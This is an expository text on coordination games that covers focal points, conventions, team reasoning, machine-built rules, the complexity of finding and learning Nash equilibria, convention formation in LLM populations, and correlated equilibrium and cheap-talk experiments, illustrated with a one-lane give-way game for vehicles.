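People also seem to use focal points much less well when they prefer different matches, even if the difference is tiny. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) had pairs of players choose between two labels, X and Y, and paid them only if they matched. In one version, matching on either label paid each player $5. In the others, matching on X paid the second player slightly or much more than the first, and matching on Y did the reverse.

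| Lower and higher payoff | First players choosing X | Second players choosing X | Chance of a match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

A difference of ten cents pushed the match rate below what tossing coins would achieve. Most players chose the label that paid their partner more, so partners often chose different labels. With larger differences, most players chose the label that paid themselves more, which also led to mismatches. Crawford and colleagues suggest that players were reasoning a few steps ahead about their partners instead of looking for an equilibrium.

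The researchers also ran a version with names from ordinary life. In the published instructions, participants imagine that they and a University of Chicago student each choose which of two Chicago skyscrapers to go to. Labels again worked well when the payoffs were equal, but much less well when the payoffs were unequal. Payoffs are also unequal in the give-way game, where going first yields 3 and waiting yields 1. If drivers handle that game without signs, they probably rely on something besides one option being slightly more conspicuous than the other.

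### Conventions

Drivers in the same country don't have to find a focal point each time they meet, because they already know which side of the road the others use. The philosopher David Lewis analysed such habits in *Convention* (1969). Sugden notes in *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* that many of the key ideas go back to David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40).

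Lewis defines a convention as a regular way of behaving in a recurring coordination problem. Nearly everyone follows it, expects others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as they do. A different regularity must also have been able to work as well. Driving on the right is a convention because everyone could have driven on the left instead. One of his examples is a phone call that gets cut off. The call resumes only if one person calls back and the other waits, so they need different roles. If the convention is that the original caller calls back, both know which role to take because they remember who called.

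In *Salience reasoning in coordination games*, Schönherr (2021) describes how a precedent is supposed to guide the next choice on Lewis's account. Suppose two friends have always met for lunch at the same restaurant.

1. The precedent is a public fact, and each friend can use it to predict where the other will go.
2. Each knows that the other reasons in the same way, so each can also predict what the other expects.
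3. They therefore have a common expectation that both will go to the usual place.
4. This expectation gives each of them a sufficient reason to go there.

Schönherr argues that the second step undermines the first. Once I know that you are predicting where I will go, I should predict your behaviour from what you expect me to do, and the fact that you went there last week is no longer evidence by itself. He proposes that each friend first predict from the precedent, without assuming anything about how the other reasons. The two friends still meet for lunch this way, and people may already reason like this.

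A precedent can also be ambiguous. Suppose two people matched yesterday in a game with two options. They can match again by both repeating their choices or by both switching. Janssen notes that the two plans are equally good, and that nothing in the theory of rational play distinguishes them. With three options the ambiguity disappears, because players who switch have no way to agree on which of the other two options to choose.

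### Does standing out give an agent a reason?

People choose what stands out, but this doesn't show that they have a good reason to. Gilbert (1989) argues in *Rationality and Salience* that rational agents have no such reason. In her example, a kidnapper puts Sally and Joe in separate cells, each with four coloured buttons. They go free if they press the same colour and die otherwise. They both hear a radio report about a party at which everything is red. Red now stands out for both of them, and each knows that it does for the other.

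Sally should press red if Joe will, but he should press it only if she will. When she tries to work out his decision, she finds that it depends on what he expects her to do. If she knows only that they are both rational and that red stands out, she never finds a reason to press red.

Gilbert then changes the radio report. In one version, it says that Sally tends to avoid whatever stands out, which gives Joe a reason to avoid red. In another, it says that both prisoners have a phobia of red and will never choose it. Red then stands out even more, but it is clearly the wrong button. Being conspicuous seems to matter only as evidence of what the other person will do.

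The philosopher Jane Heal argued that both agents have good reason to choose the option that stands out, because this is the only reliable way to coordinate. Gilbert replies that pressing blue would work equally well if they both did it. Red is more reliable only if people tend to choose what stands out, and that tendency is a fact about human psychology that doesn't follow from the prisoners' rationality.

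The philosopher David Gauthier tried to fix the problem by redescribing the game. Two people want to meet at one of two London stations, and St Pancras is the one that stands out. Meeting is worth 5 to each, and failing to meet is worth 0. Gauthier's players choose between seeking the station that stands out and picking one at random. If both seek it, they get 5 each, while any other combination gives them 2.5 on average, so seeking is the best equilibrium. Gilbert objects that a player has no reason to adopt this description unless the other will too. Janssen adds that players who can think of seeking the conspicuous station can also think of seeking the inconspicuous one. If both do that, they also get 5 each, so the redescribed game again has two best equilibria.

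Lewis's more modest answer was that it is enough for each agent to believe the others will choose what stands out when they have no better reason to choose anything. Gilbert agrees that this would work, but notes that everyone could then be acting on reasons while wrongly thinking that everyone else is acting on impulse. She finds it more plausible that people actually feel drawn to what stands out, know that others feel the same, and see no reason to resist.

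Gilbert's argument seems right if, as she assumes, each agent asks what it should do given what the other will do. The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach rejected that assumption. In their theory of team reasoning, an agent who identifies with a group asks "What should we do?", works out the best combination of actions for the group, and does its own part.

The difference is clearest in the game Hi-Lo, where two players get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing otherwise. Almost anyone would choose High. Yet ordinary best-response reasoning implies only that each player should match the other's choice, whereas a team reasoner concludes directly that both should choose High.

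Bacharach also had a theory of how labels affect this choice. In an example that Janssen describes, two players win a prize if they pick the same one of ten wooden blocks. Two blocks are yellow and eight are red. Everyone notices the colours, but a player may not notice that one of the red blocks has a wavy grain. If both players choose yellow, they match half the time, because they can't tell the two yellow blocks apart. If a player who notices the grain chooses the wavy block, they match only if the other player has noticed it too. Under Bacharach's theory, a player should therefore choose the wavy block only if the chance that the other has noticed it, v, is above ½.

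That advice is best for a player who has noticed the grain, but it can be bad for the pair. Two players both notice it with probability v² and both miss it with probability (1 − v)², so they match with probability v² + ½(1 − v)². This is above ½ only if v is above 2/3. If v is 0.6, pairs match 44% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone ignored the grain. Designers of robots with different cameras face the same choice, and using a distinction that one camera often misses may make the robots coordinate less often.

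In team reasoning, Gilbert's prisoners each ask which rule would serve them best if they both followed it. "Press the colour that stands out" guarantees a match. "Press one that doesn't" leaves three colours, and the prisoners would match a third of the time if they couldn't tell these apart. Because they can, other rules also guarantee a match. For example, "press the first colour in alphabetical order" would have them both press blue. Team reasoning narrows the choice to rules that work, but the prisoners still need some shared sense of which of those rules comes to mind first.

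They also need to know that they are on the same team. In the stag hunt, a hunter who cares about his own payoff should join in only if the other is more than 2/3 likely to reason as a team member, which is the same threshold as before.

Colman and Gold, who reviewed the theory and the experiments, conclude that team reasoning solves the coordination problem convincingly. Radzvilas (2016), in *Strategic Interdependence, Hypothetical Bargaining, and Mutual Advantage in Non-Cooperative Games*, is more cautious. He also considers a rival theory, in which people imagine what they would agree to if they could bargain, and act on it. He finds both theories compelling as accounts of how a certain type of person reasons, but thinks neither settles how people in general coordinate. His caution seems fair, since Hi-Lo is an easy case and the players in the ten-cent experiment evidently did not act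 as a team.

### Rules built into machines

A designer can program a machine to follow a convention, so the convention doesn't have to be compelling. It is harder to find a rule that leads every agent to the same equilibrium from the information it has.

In 1995, Maier Fenster, Sarit Kraus and Jeffrey Rosenschein tried to give machines something like Schelling's focal points. Their agents had to choose the same object from a set without communicating, so they looked for properties that set one object apart, such as being the only one of its kind or lying at an extreme. Simulations in randomly generated worlds suggested that this method could be an effective rule of thumb. The method helps agents that need to make the same choice, but two identical vehicles at a passage need to make different choices.

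Craig Boutilier's 1996 work on teams with a common payoff gives a rule that can assign agents different roles. Every agent knows an ordered list of the agents and an ordered list of the actions. The first agent takes the first listed action that belongs to any of the best joint plans. The second takes the first listed action that belongs to a best plan containing the first agent's choice, and so on. Each agent can work out the whole sequence by itself. Ten robots using this rule would fill ten loading bays every time, while robots choosing at random would do so about once in 2,750 attempts. For the rule to work, all the robots must have the same two lists and agree on which joint plans are best.

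Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz instead restricted what agents may do. They called such restrictions social laws, and a useful law prevents conflicts while leaving every agent able to reach its goals. In one of their examples, robots on a grid must keep moving along a single winding loop that visits every square. They can't collide because they all move in the same direction, one square at a time. But on a ten-by-ten grid, a robot may need 99 moves to reach a square that it could otherwise reach in 18 or fewer. Shoham and Tennenholtz also described faster laws, and they proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

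A social law may also need enforcement, because a robot in a hurry might gain by taking a shortcut across the loop while the others obey. If a rule picks out a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by breaking it while the others obey.

If each vehicle in the give-way game displays a different serial number, the vehicles can follow the rule "the vehicle with the lower serial number goes." The rule selects one of the game's two pure equilibria, so neither vehicle gains by disobeying. They average 2 each, compared with 0.375 in the mixed equilibrium. The rule is unfair to vehicles with high numbers, which nearly always wait. A designer can fix this by letting the lower number go when the sum of the two numbers is even and the higher number go when it is odd.

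The vehicles can still misread the numbers. Suppose each independently gets the order wrong with probability e. If both are right or both are wrong, one goes and one waits, and they average 2. If only one is wrong, they are equally likely to both go or both wait, and they average −2. The expected payoff for each is therefore

2 × (1 − 2e(1 − e)) − 2 × 2e(1 − e) = 2 − 8e(1 − e).

At an error rate of 1%, this is about 1.92. The rule does better than the mixed equilibrium until the error rate reaches about 28%.

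Disagreement about the rule does the same damage. If a fraction e of the vehicles come from a manufacturer that chose "higher number goes", and vehicles meet at random, the same formula gives the average payoff. With 10% of vehicles on the other rule, the average is 1.28. With half on each, it is 0, which is worse than vehicles with no rule would get by playing the mixed equilibrium, even if both rules are good.

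### Does a rule only move the agreement to an earlier time?

For rules that designers build in, it plainly does, since "lower number goes" has to reach every manufacturer before the vehicles meet.

Players can form a convention without meeting to agree on it, but they rely on information from earlier play. In an experiment by Alberti, Hargreaves Heap and Sugden, reported in *The emergence of salience*, people who repeatedly played similar games at first matched each other's choices no more often than chance, but gradually reached the rates typical of games with obvious focal points.

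Focal points fit the claim less well. Strangers who both choose Grand Central Station as a meeting place have never agreed on anything or watched each other play. They rely on a common background from growing up around the same maps, films and train timetables. That background is less than an agreement, but it still has to exist before they need it, and two machines from different makers may not have one.

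The best counterexample is the global game, in which the hunters share no rule but reach the same equilibrium by removing dominated strategies. They still need common knowledge of the game and of how their observations can be wrong. The method also doesn't help when the equilibria are tied, which is when a rule is most useful.

Agreeing on a rule in advance still helps a lot, because a fleet has to settle on "lower number goes" only once and can then use it at every later meeting without a radio. But a rule can use only facts that both vehicles can observe when they meet. Suppose the vehicle with the higher number is carrying an injured passenger, so that going first is worth 10 to it instead of 3, and the other vehicle can't see this. The rule makes it wait, and the two vehicles get a total of 4 instead of the 11 they could have had. To get 11, the vehicle would need some way to tell the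 other about its passenger.

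## Can agents compute or learn an equilibrium on their own?

A rule for choosing among equilibria is useful only if agents can find the equilibria. In the give-way game, anyone can find them by hand. In a large game, the calculation may take longer than the agents have, and an agent that knows only its own payoffs can't do the calculation without learning something about the other agents.

### How hard is the calculation?

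One way to find an equilibrium of a two-agent game is to guess which actions each agent uses with positive probability, then solve linear equations for the probabilities, like the one that gave 3/8 in the give-way game. But an agent with n actions could use any of 2ⁿ − 1 sets of actions, so if both agents have 20 actions, there are about a trillion pairs of sets to try.

Better methods exist and often work well in practice, but nobody has found one that is fast for every game. In 2006, Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two agents. PPAD problems are like a road puzzle in which every town has at most one road in and one road out, and a traveller starts in a town with no road in. The route must end somewhere, because there are finitely many towns and looping back would require an extra road into some town. But the route may pass through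 an enormous number of towns, and no known method reliably finds the end much faster than driving there. A fast method for finding Nash equilibria would solve every puzzle of this type quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

Finding a particular equilibrium is probably even harder. Finding the one with the highest total payoff is NP-hard, so it is at least as hard as finding a large group of people in a network who all know one another. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) describes a 1989 proof that turns this network problem into a question about whether a game has an equilibrium with a given payoff. Telling whether a game has one equilibrium or several is also NP-hard, so an agent that has found an equilibrium in a large game may have no practical way to check whether the others could have found a different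 one.

Two-agent zero-sum games are much easier, because each agent can simply maximise its own worst case. The penalty taker from the earlier example chooses a probability p of kicking right, and wants the largest chance of scoring, v, that satisfies

0.6(1 − p) + 0.3p ≥ v and 0.2(1 − p) + 0.9p ≥ v.

The first condition applies when the keeper jumps to his left (the kicker's right), and the second when he jumps to his right. The answer is p = 0.4 and v = 0.48, as before. Problems with a linear goal and linear constraints are called linear programs, and computers can solve them quickly even with thousands of actions.

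### Do copies of a solver agree?

Suppose a solver for the give-way game starts with both vehicles waiting, then switches one vehicle at a time to its best response. If it begins with the northbound vehicle, that vehicle switches to Go, the southbound vehicle's best response is to keep waiting, and the solver stops. If it begins with the southbound vehicle, it returns the opposite equilibrium. Two vehicles running identical code can still collide if the code begins with "my own vehicle", because each finds the equilibrium in which it goes first.

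The equilibrium a solver finds can also depend on where it starts. A solver that starts with the southbound vehicle going and the northbound one waiting stops immediately, because that is already an equilibrium. If the solver draws its starting point at random, the copies need the same random numbers. They also need to break ties the same way. A hunter who expects a stag hunter with probability exactly 2/3 is indifferent between stag and hare, so a rounding error could determine which one the solver picks.

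### Agents that know only their own payoffs

*The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures* (Hart and Mansour, 2007) examines how much information agents must exchange to reach a Nash equilibrium if each starts out knowing only its own payoffs. In the paper's model, agents exchange information through their actions, which they all see after each round. If n agents have two actions each, finding a pure equilibrium, or establishing that there is none, takes at least 2ⁿ bits in the worst case, which is over a million bits for 20 agents and over a billion for 30.

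The proof splits the agents into two teams. Each team has a secret list of combinations of everyone's actions, and its members get 2 each if the agents play a combination on the list. Otherwise, two members of the team play matching pennies, so one of them always wants to switch. A combination is therefore a pure equilibrium only if it is on both lists. In the worst case, finding out whether the lists overlap takes one bit for each of the 2ⁿ possible combinations.

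Reaching a mixed equilibrium also requires communication that grows exponentially with the number of agents. Hart and Mansour show that agents in the same games can reach a correlated equilibrium, in which they follow recommendations from a shared random signal, with communication that grows only polynomially. The size of the payoff tables, which doubles with every extra agent, therefore can't alone explain the exponential requirement.

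Agents may still need a lot of communication to find an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount by switching strategies. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, proved that for some fixed level of accuracy, the communication required grows exponentially with the number of agents. For two agents with N actions each, it grows at least as fast as some power of N. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, Göös and Rubinstein later raised this lower bound to nearly N², which is close to the communication needed to send a whole payoff table.

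Checking a proposed equilibrium takes much less computation than finding one. Each agent works out whether it would rather switch from its own part of the plan, then reports yes or no. This is a strong practical argument for having a designer, such as a road authority, propose a plan instead of leaving agents to search for one.

### Can agents learn an equilibrium by playing?

Economists often reply that agents don't need to compute an equilibrium because they will reach one through experience. Babichenko and Rubinstein quote the computer scientist Kamal Jain's answer: "If your laptop can't find it, then neither can the market."

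Most learning rules are uncoupled, meaning that an agent adjusts its strategy using its own payoffs and what it sees the others do, but not the others' payoffs. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proved that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule reaches equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with only one equilibrium.

In one example, three agents have two actions each. Agent 1 wants to differ from agent 2, agent 2 from agent 3, and agent 3 from agent 1. In the only equilibrium, all three randomise, and each agent's probabilities must leave another agent indifferent between its two actions. If agent 3 gets a for playing its first action when agent 1 plays its second, and 1 for the reverse, agent 1 must play its first action with probability a/(a + 1). Agent 1's equilibrium strategy therefore depends on a payoff that only agent 3 knows.

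1. Suppose a = 1 and every agent should play its first action half the time, but agent 1 has drifted to 0.6.
2. If a were 1.5, agent 1 would be right to play 0.6, and a successful learning rule would have to keep it there.
3. Agent 1 can't tell these two games apart, because its own payoffs and the behaviour it sees are the same in both. It therefore stays at 0.6 when a = 1 as well.
4. The same argument applies to the other two agents, so none of them corrects its own drift. Hart and Mas-Colell show that some small disturbances then never die out, and the equilibrium is unstable.

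Aumann and Brandenburger showed that rational agents who know their own payoffs and what the others will do must be in equilibrium. An uncoupled learner uses the same information, so, as Hart and Mas-Colell point out, reaching an equilibrium is more demanding than being in one.

Hart and Mas-Colell show in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that agents who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium whenever one exists. They search for it by having any agent that could do better try something else at random. With many agents, this search can take exponentially long, as the communication results imply. Uncoupled learning also works in some special families of games, such as two-agent zero-sum games, where an agent can infer the other's payoffs from its own.

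Newer results narrow down which mixed equilibria agents can learn. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) proves that, under a family of simple uncoupled rules, agents can converge to a mixed equilibrium only if no other profile is better for all of them, ignoring the parts of their payoffs that they can't influence. Agents using these rules therefore can't converge to the mixed equilibrium of the give-way game, because both vehicles do better in a pure one. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) considers learners that also anticipate where play is heading. These learners can reach a mixed equilibrium in a four-agent example, but they can't reach it in a second game with the same payoff matrices and a different pattern of who affects whom.

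Even agents that know all the payoffs can fail to reach an equilibrium. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, an early version of their impossibility theorem, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) studied all deterministic rules for updating strategies that depend only on the agents' current strategies. They found a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which every such rule fails to converge to the equilibria from some starting points. They also found a sizeable set of games in which such rules fail to converge even to approximate equilibria, where no agent could gain more than about 0.09 by switching strategies, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1.

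The theorem for exact equilibria has limited scope because its proof uses a demanding definition of convergence and a rock-paper-scissors variant with a continuous loop of equilibria, which almost no game has. Biggar and colleagues, two of whom helped prove the original theorem, point out that a simple rule works for other games, which is to pick an equilibrium and move straight towards it. But the agents have to solve the game before they take the first step, and they all have to pick the same equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if a rule worked in every game and each of its steps were quick to compute, every problem in PPAD could be solved quickly. They have proved this for rules that move straight towards an equilibrium, but the general conjecture remains open.

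### Can rational agents learn to predict each other?

Agents could try to predict one another instead of following a fixed learning rule. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) shows that this can also fail. In its example, two people play matching pennies every day, and the loser buys the winner an ice cream, a milkshake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on how the coins land. Neither knows how much the other likes each prize.

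Suppose A wins when the coins match, and expects B to play tails. A will then play tails for certain. If B predicts A well, B expects this and plays heads, so A's prediction was wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them randomises, and a rational player randomises only when heads and tails are exactly equally good. After any given number of days, a player could have reached only finitely many predictions, but tastes can take any value in a continuous range, so the chance that a player's tastes produce an exact tie is zero.

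Foster and Young extend the result to players who plan ahead, whatever their initial beliefs. The players' long-run frequencies of heads and tails may still look like an equilibrium to an observer, even though the players never learn to predict each other.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had been more hopeful in 1993, concluding that rational players learn to predict each other if each initially gives some positive probability to the strategy the other is actually using. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, object that a player can give positive probability to only a tiny share of the possible strategies, so including the right one takes luck or a shared convention. Suppose one driver always keeps right, but a second believes the first will soon switch to the left for good, and each day thinks the switch will probably happen that day. The second driver therefore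 keeps left every day, and the two never coordinate, however much evidence the second sees. Goyal and Janssen seem right that learning to coordinate requires some shared expectations at the start.

### What no-regret learning reaches

Some learning rules are designed only to leave an agent with no regret, meaning that its long-run average payoff is at least as high as the best single action would have earned against what the others actually did. The poker programs described earlier use this idea to approach a Nash equilibrium in two-agent zero-sum games. In any game, when all agents follow no-regret rules, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern in which no agent would gain by committing in advance to a single action.

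Agents that have no regret may coordinate well or badly. If two vehicles meet at the passage every day and take turns going first, they average 2 each. Neither has any regret, because against the same behaviour by the other vehicle, always going would have averaged −0.5 and always waiting 0.5. In the passing-side game, two vehicles that choose sides by tossing separate coins every day succeed only half the time, but they have no regret either, because a fixed side would also have worked only half the time.

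Average play can also converge while actual play keeps cycling or becomes chaotic, as in cases that Milionis and colleagues cite. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, not entirely seriously, a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which coordination must be present in either the type of equilibrium or the learning process.

### Learning to match by trial and error

Simple coordination games are much easier than theorems about games in general might suggest. In *Learning How to Cooperate*, Crawford and Haller (1990) showed how players who want the same outcome in a repeated game can use a past success as a focal point. If there are two options and the players have no shared names for them, each chooses at random until they match, and then both repeat their choices.

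They match with probability ½ in each round. If T is the expected number of rounds up to and including the first match, then

T = 1 + ½T, so T = 2.

The two agents fail once on average before they succeed, and the chance of ten failures in a row is about one in a thousand. After a failure, they would fail again if both kept their choices or both switched, so they have to keep randomising until they match.

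Players match sooner with three options than with two. They match immediately with probability 1/3. If they don't, they have tried two different options, so both choose the remaining one and match in the second round. The average is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3 rounds. Goyal and Janssen note that this plan is uniquely best, so each player can work it out alone. With two options, the players still need to know whether to repeat a success or alternate, as described in the previous section. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* reports that people don't always find the best plan even when it is unique, and that irrelevant information can make it harder to find.

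Identical vehicles can settle into different roles by trial and error, but they may crash while learning. If each vehicle goes with probability ½ at every meeting until exactly one goes, a pair needs two meetings on average, and there is one collision for every two pairs. If each goes with probability ¼ instead, there is only one collision for every six pairs, but a pair needs about 2.7 meetings on average.

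All of this depends on agents seeing what happened. Vehicles that never learned the outcome would keep matching half the time, no matter how many rounds they played. In the three-option game, players who learn only that they failed, and choose at random again each time, need three rounds on average instead of 5/3. Hart and Mansour count each visible choice between two actions as one bit of communication. By that measure, learners do communicate, though only through their actions. Agents who meet only once have no earlier actions to learn from.

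### How conventions form in populations

Agents who keep changing partners can still learn from how the population behaves. In 1993 the economist H. Peyton Young modelled agents who look at a sample of recent actions, choose a best response to it and occasionally make a mistake. In his model, a convention lasts until enough mistakes happen close together to shift the population to another convention.

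In a stag hunt where each hunter samples ten actions, a hunter in a population that hunts hares switches to stag only if at least seven of the sampled actions are stag, while a hunter in a population that hunts stags switches to hare if at least four are hare. If mistakes are rare, four mistakes coincide far more often than seven, so the population spends most of its time hunting hares. Young's agents therefore tend towards the risk-dominant equilibrium without calculating which one it is. In the passing-side game, the two conventions are equally stable, and early chance events decide which one forms first.

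Language models can form conventions in a similar way. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired agents at random from populations of 24. Each agent chose one of ten letters, gained points if its partner chose the same one and lost points otherwise. Agents had a record of their last five meetings, including their partners' choices, but their prompts didn't mention a wider population. With three of the four models, released in 2023 and 2024, the whole population settled on one letter within 15 rounds, but the oldest model took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

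The choice of letter wasn't purely random. When the whole alphabet was available, populations always settled on A, which individual agents already preferred. With ten letters that didn't include A, agents based on two of the models showed no clear preference at first, yet their populations still favoured certain letters. The researchers traced this bias to how agents responded to different histories of success and failure.

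Critics argued that the results could reflect data leakage, meaning that the models may have read about this type of game during training. The researchers responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), but accepted that more work is needed. Leakage could explain why the agents knew how to play, but it doesn't fully explain how they came to agree. Populations of the same model could settle on different letters, so the agents also had to learn from one another's choices.

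Ashery and colleagues then took populations that had already settled on a name and added agents that always used a different one. When this minority was large enough, everyone else adopted its name. The minority had to be larger to replace a name that populations tended to choose anyway. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25% of the group.

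## How much does a shared signal or a little communication add?

Two identical vehicles at the one-lane passage get only 0.375 each in the equilibrium where both use the same strategy. A traffic light that gives one of them priority at random would raise this to 2, without the vehicles exchanging any messages. Correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, describes what agents can achieve with such a signal.

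### Correlated equilibrium

Suppose a strategy profile is drawn at random from a probability distribution that all the agents know, and each agent learns only its own recommended action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by deviating from its recommendation while the others follow theirs. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are independent.

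Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, wrote this condition as a set of inequalities. With two agents, let p(j, k) be the probability that the recommendations are j for the first agent and k for the second, and let u₁(j, k) be the first agent's payoff. For every action j and every alternative q, the first agent must satisfy

Σₖ p(j, k) × [u₁(j, k) − u₁(q, k)] ≥ 0,

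where the sum covers all the second agent's actions k. The bracket is what the first agent would lose by switching from j to q when the second plays k. The second agent has matching inequalities.

A fair traffic light shows green to one vehicle and red to the other, so Go-Wait and Wait-Go each have probability ½.

- A vehicle that sees green knows the other sees red. It gets 3 by going and 0 by waiting, so the sum is ½ × (3 − 0) = 1.5.
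- A vehicle that sees red knows the other sees green. It gets 1 by waiting and −4 by going, so the sum is ½ × (1 + 4) = 2.5.

Both sums are positive, so obeying is best in both cases, and each vehicle averages ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. No outcome of the game gives the pair more than 4 in total, so no other signal could raise this average.

One random bit is enough to coordinate the vehicles, and it carries no information about them, their passengers or their programs. The light works because it gives the vehicles different roles. A coin toss that both could see would not do this if they had no other way to tell themselves apart. If they can already tell northbound from southbound, a built-in convention such as "northbound goes" gives the same total payoff without a signal, and the light only makes the result fairer.

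Some signals work only if each agent's recommendation is private. In Aumann's version of Chicken, two drivers get 6 each if both hold back and nothing if both dare. If only one dares, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. A fair coin toss between the two pure equilibria gives each driver 4.5 on average, and the mixed equilibrium gives about 4.67. In Aumann's solution, one of the three outcomes in which at least one driver holds back is drawn at random with equal probability, and each driver is told only their own move. A driver told to hold back knows the other is equally likely to hold back or dare, and so expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from daring. A driver told to dare gets 7 by obeying and would get 6 by holding back. Each driver therefore does best to obey if the other does, and averages 5. If the recommendations were public, either driver could gain by daring whenever both were told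 to hold back.

A signal can't make agents act against a dominant strategy. In Aumann's example of the prisoner's dilemma, tossing a coin to decide which agent defects and which cooperates would give each agent 3 on average, compared with 2 from mutual cooperation. But the agent chosen to cooperate would always do better by defecting.

Aumann also proved that if agents have a common prior and it is common knowledge that they are all rational, their actions follow a correlated equilibrium. They can still fail to coordinate. In the passing-side game, choosing sides by separate coin tosses is a correlated equilibrium, and it fails half the time.

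The inequalities that define a correlated equilibrium are linear, so a designer with a two-agent payoff table can use linear programming to find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff. No comparably fast method is known for finding the best Nash equilibrium.

People don't always follow recommendations, even when doing so is in their interest. Crawford describes an experiment by Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio in which players received a public, non-binding suggestion about which equilibrium to play. When the suggested equilibrium was efficient and treated the players equally, they coordinated 98% of the time, compared with 40% without a suggestion. When the suggested equilibrium was unfair, they coordinated only 16% of the time.

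### When is a message believable?

Cheap talk means messages that cost nothing to send and don't bind the sender. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, rejected both the view that such messages generally lead to efficient equilibria and the view that they are never credible. They proposed two tests, which Duffy and Feltovich used to predict the results of their experiments:

- A message is self-committing if the sender's best action is to do what it announced, provided the other agent believes it.
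- A message is self-signalling if the sender wants the other agent to believe it only when it is true.

In the give-way game, "I'm going" passes both tests. If the other vehicle believes the message and waits, the sender should go. A vehicle that planned to wait would do worse by sending it, because both vehicles would then wait and it would get 0 instead of the 1 it gets when the other goes.

The promise "I'll hunt the stag" passes only the first test. It fails the second because a hunter who plans to hunt the hare also wants the other to believe it, since he gets 3 if the other hunts the stag and 2 if the other hunts the hare. Aumann argued in 1990 that an agreement to play the better equilibrium in such a game therefore conveys no information.

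### What the experiments found

The stag hunt of Cooper and colleagues (1992) avoids this problem. Its safe action pays the same whatever the other player does, so a player who chooses it gains nothing by lying. The table compares this game with three others. "Success" means reaching the better equilibrium in the 1992 experiment and either pure equilibrium in the others.

| Game | Experimenters | No messages | One player announces | Both announce |
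| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stag hunt | Cooper and colleagues, 1992 | 0% | 53% | 90% |
| Battle of the Sexes | Cooper and colleagues, 1989 | 41% | 95% | 55% |
| Stag hunt | Duffy and Feltovich | 51% | 84% | – |
| Chicken | Duffy and Feltovich | 48% | 53% | – |

Agranov, in *Communication in Games*, gives 48% instead of 41% for the Battle of the Sexes without messages, which hardly changes the comparison.

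Crawford explains why two announcements help in the stag hunt and hurt in the Battle of the Sexes. Stag hunters need reassurance, and each is more confident after hearing from the other. In the Battle of the Sexes, one player has to give way, so two players who both announce their favourite are no better off than before. Three rounds of announcements raised success only from 55% to 63%. When only one player spoke, the pair almost always settled on the speaker's favourite. But the experimenters had already broken the tie by choosing the speaker, whereas two vehicles with radios would still have to settle which one speaks.

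Messages helped much less in Chicken. Its pure equilibria resemble those of the give-way game, but players get 70 each if both hold back, while a player who holds back alone gets only 50. A player who plans to hold back therefore wants the other to believe they will dare. In the give-way game, both vehicles do badly if both wait, so a message from one of them should help more than it did in Chicken.

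Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, tested Aumann's argument in three stag hunts where a player who chooses the safe action still gains if the other takes the risk. Pairs reached the better equilibrium 86% of the time when one player sent a message before acting, and 19% of the time without messages. When senders had to choose their action before writing the message, a promise to take the risk led to the better equilibrium only 46% of the time, and the results did not differ significantly from those without messages. This fits the theory quite well, because a sender who has already chosen the safe action loses nothing by lying, while one who sends the message first and expects to be believed does best by keeping the promise.

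Charness also reports a less encouraging study by Clark, Kay and Sefton, in which both players announced their plans in a similar game. They announced the risky action 81% of the time but took it only 42% of the time. Without messages, players took it 19% of the time. So messages can help even when the sender has a reason to lie, but how much they help varies a lot between experiments.

### Why two speakers can do worse than one coin

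Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, showed that identical agents can't achieve complete coordination by talking if they have even a slight conflict of interest. In his model, both agents announce an action at the same time. If the announcements form an equilibrium, they play it. Otherwise they announce again, and if they run out of rounds, they play the mixed equilibrium.

In the give-way game with one round of announcements, let q be the probability that a vehicle announces Go. Announcing Go yields 0.375q + 3(1 − q), and announcing Wait yields q + 0.375(1 − q). These are equal when q is about 0.81, which gives each vehicle an expected payoff of 0.88. A second round raises this to 0.99, but more rounds never raise it above 1, because each vehicle is more likely to announce Go when more rounds remain. With a single shared random bit and no announcements, each vehicle's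 expected payoff is 2.

If the vehicles can tell their directions apart, they can use messages to simulate a coin flip. Each sends a random 0 or 1 at the same moment, and the northbound vehicle goes if the digits match. Neither can bias the result alone, because the other's digit is random. The difficulty in Farrell's model therefore arises because the vehicles use their messages to argue for the outcome they prefer.

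### When everyone talks and nobody agrees

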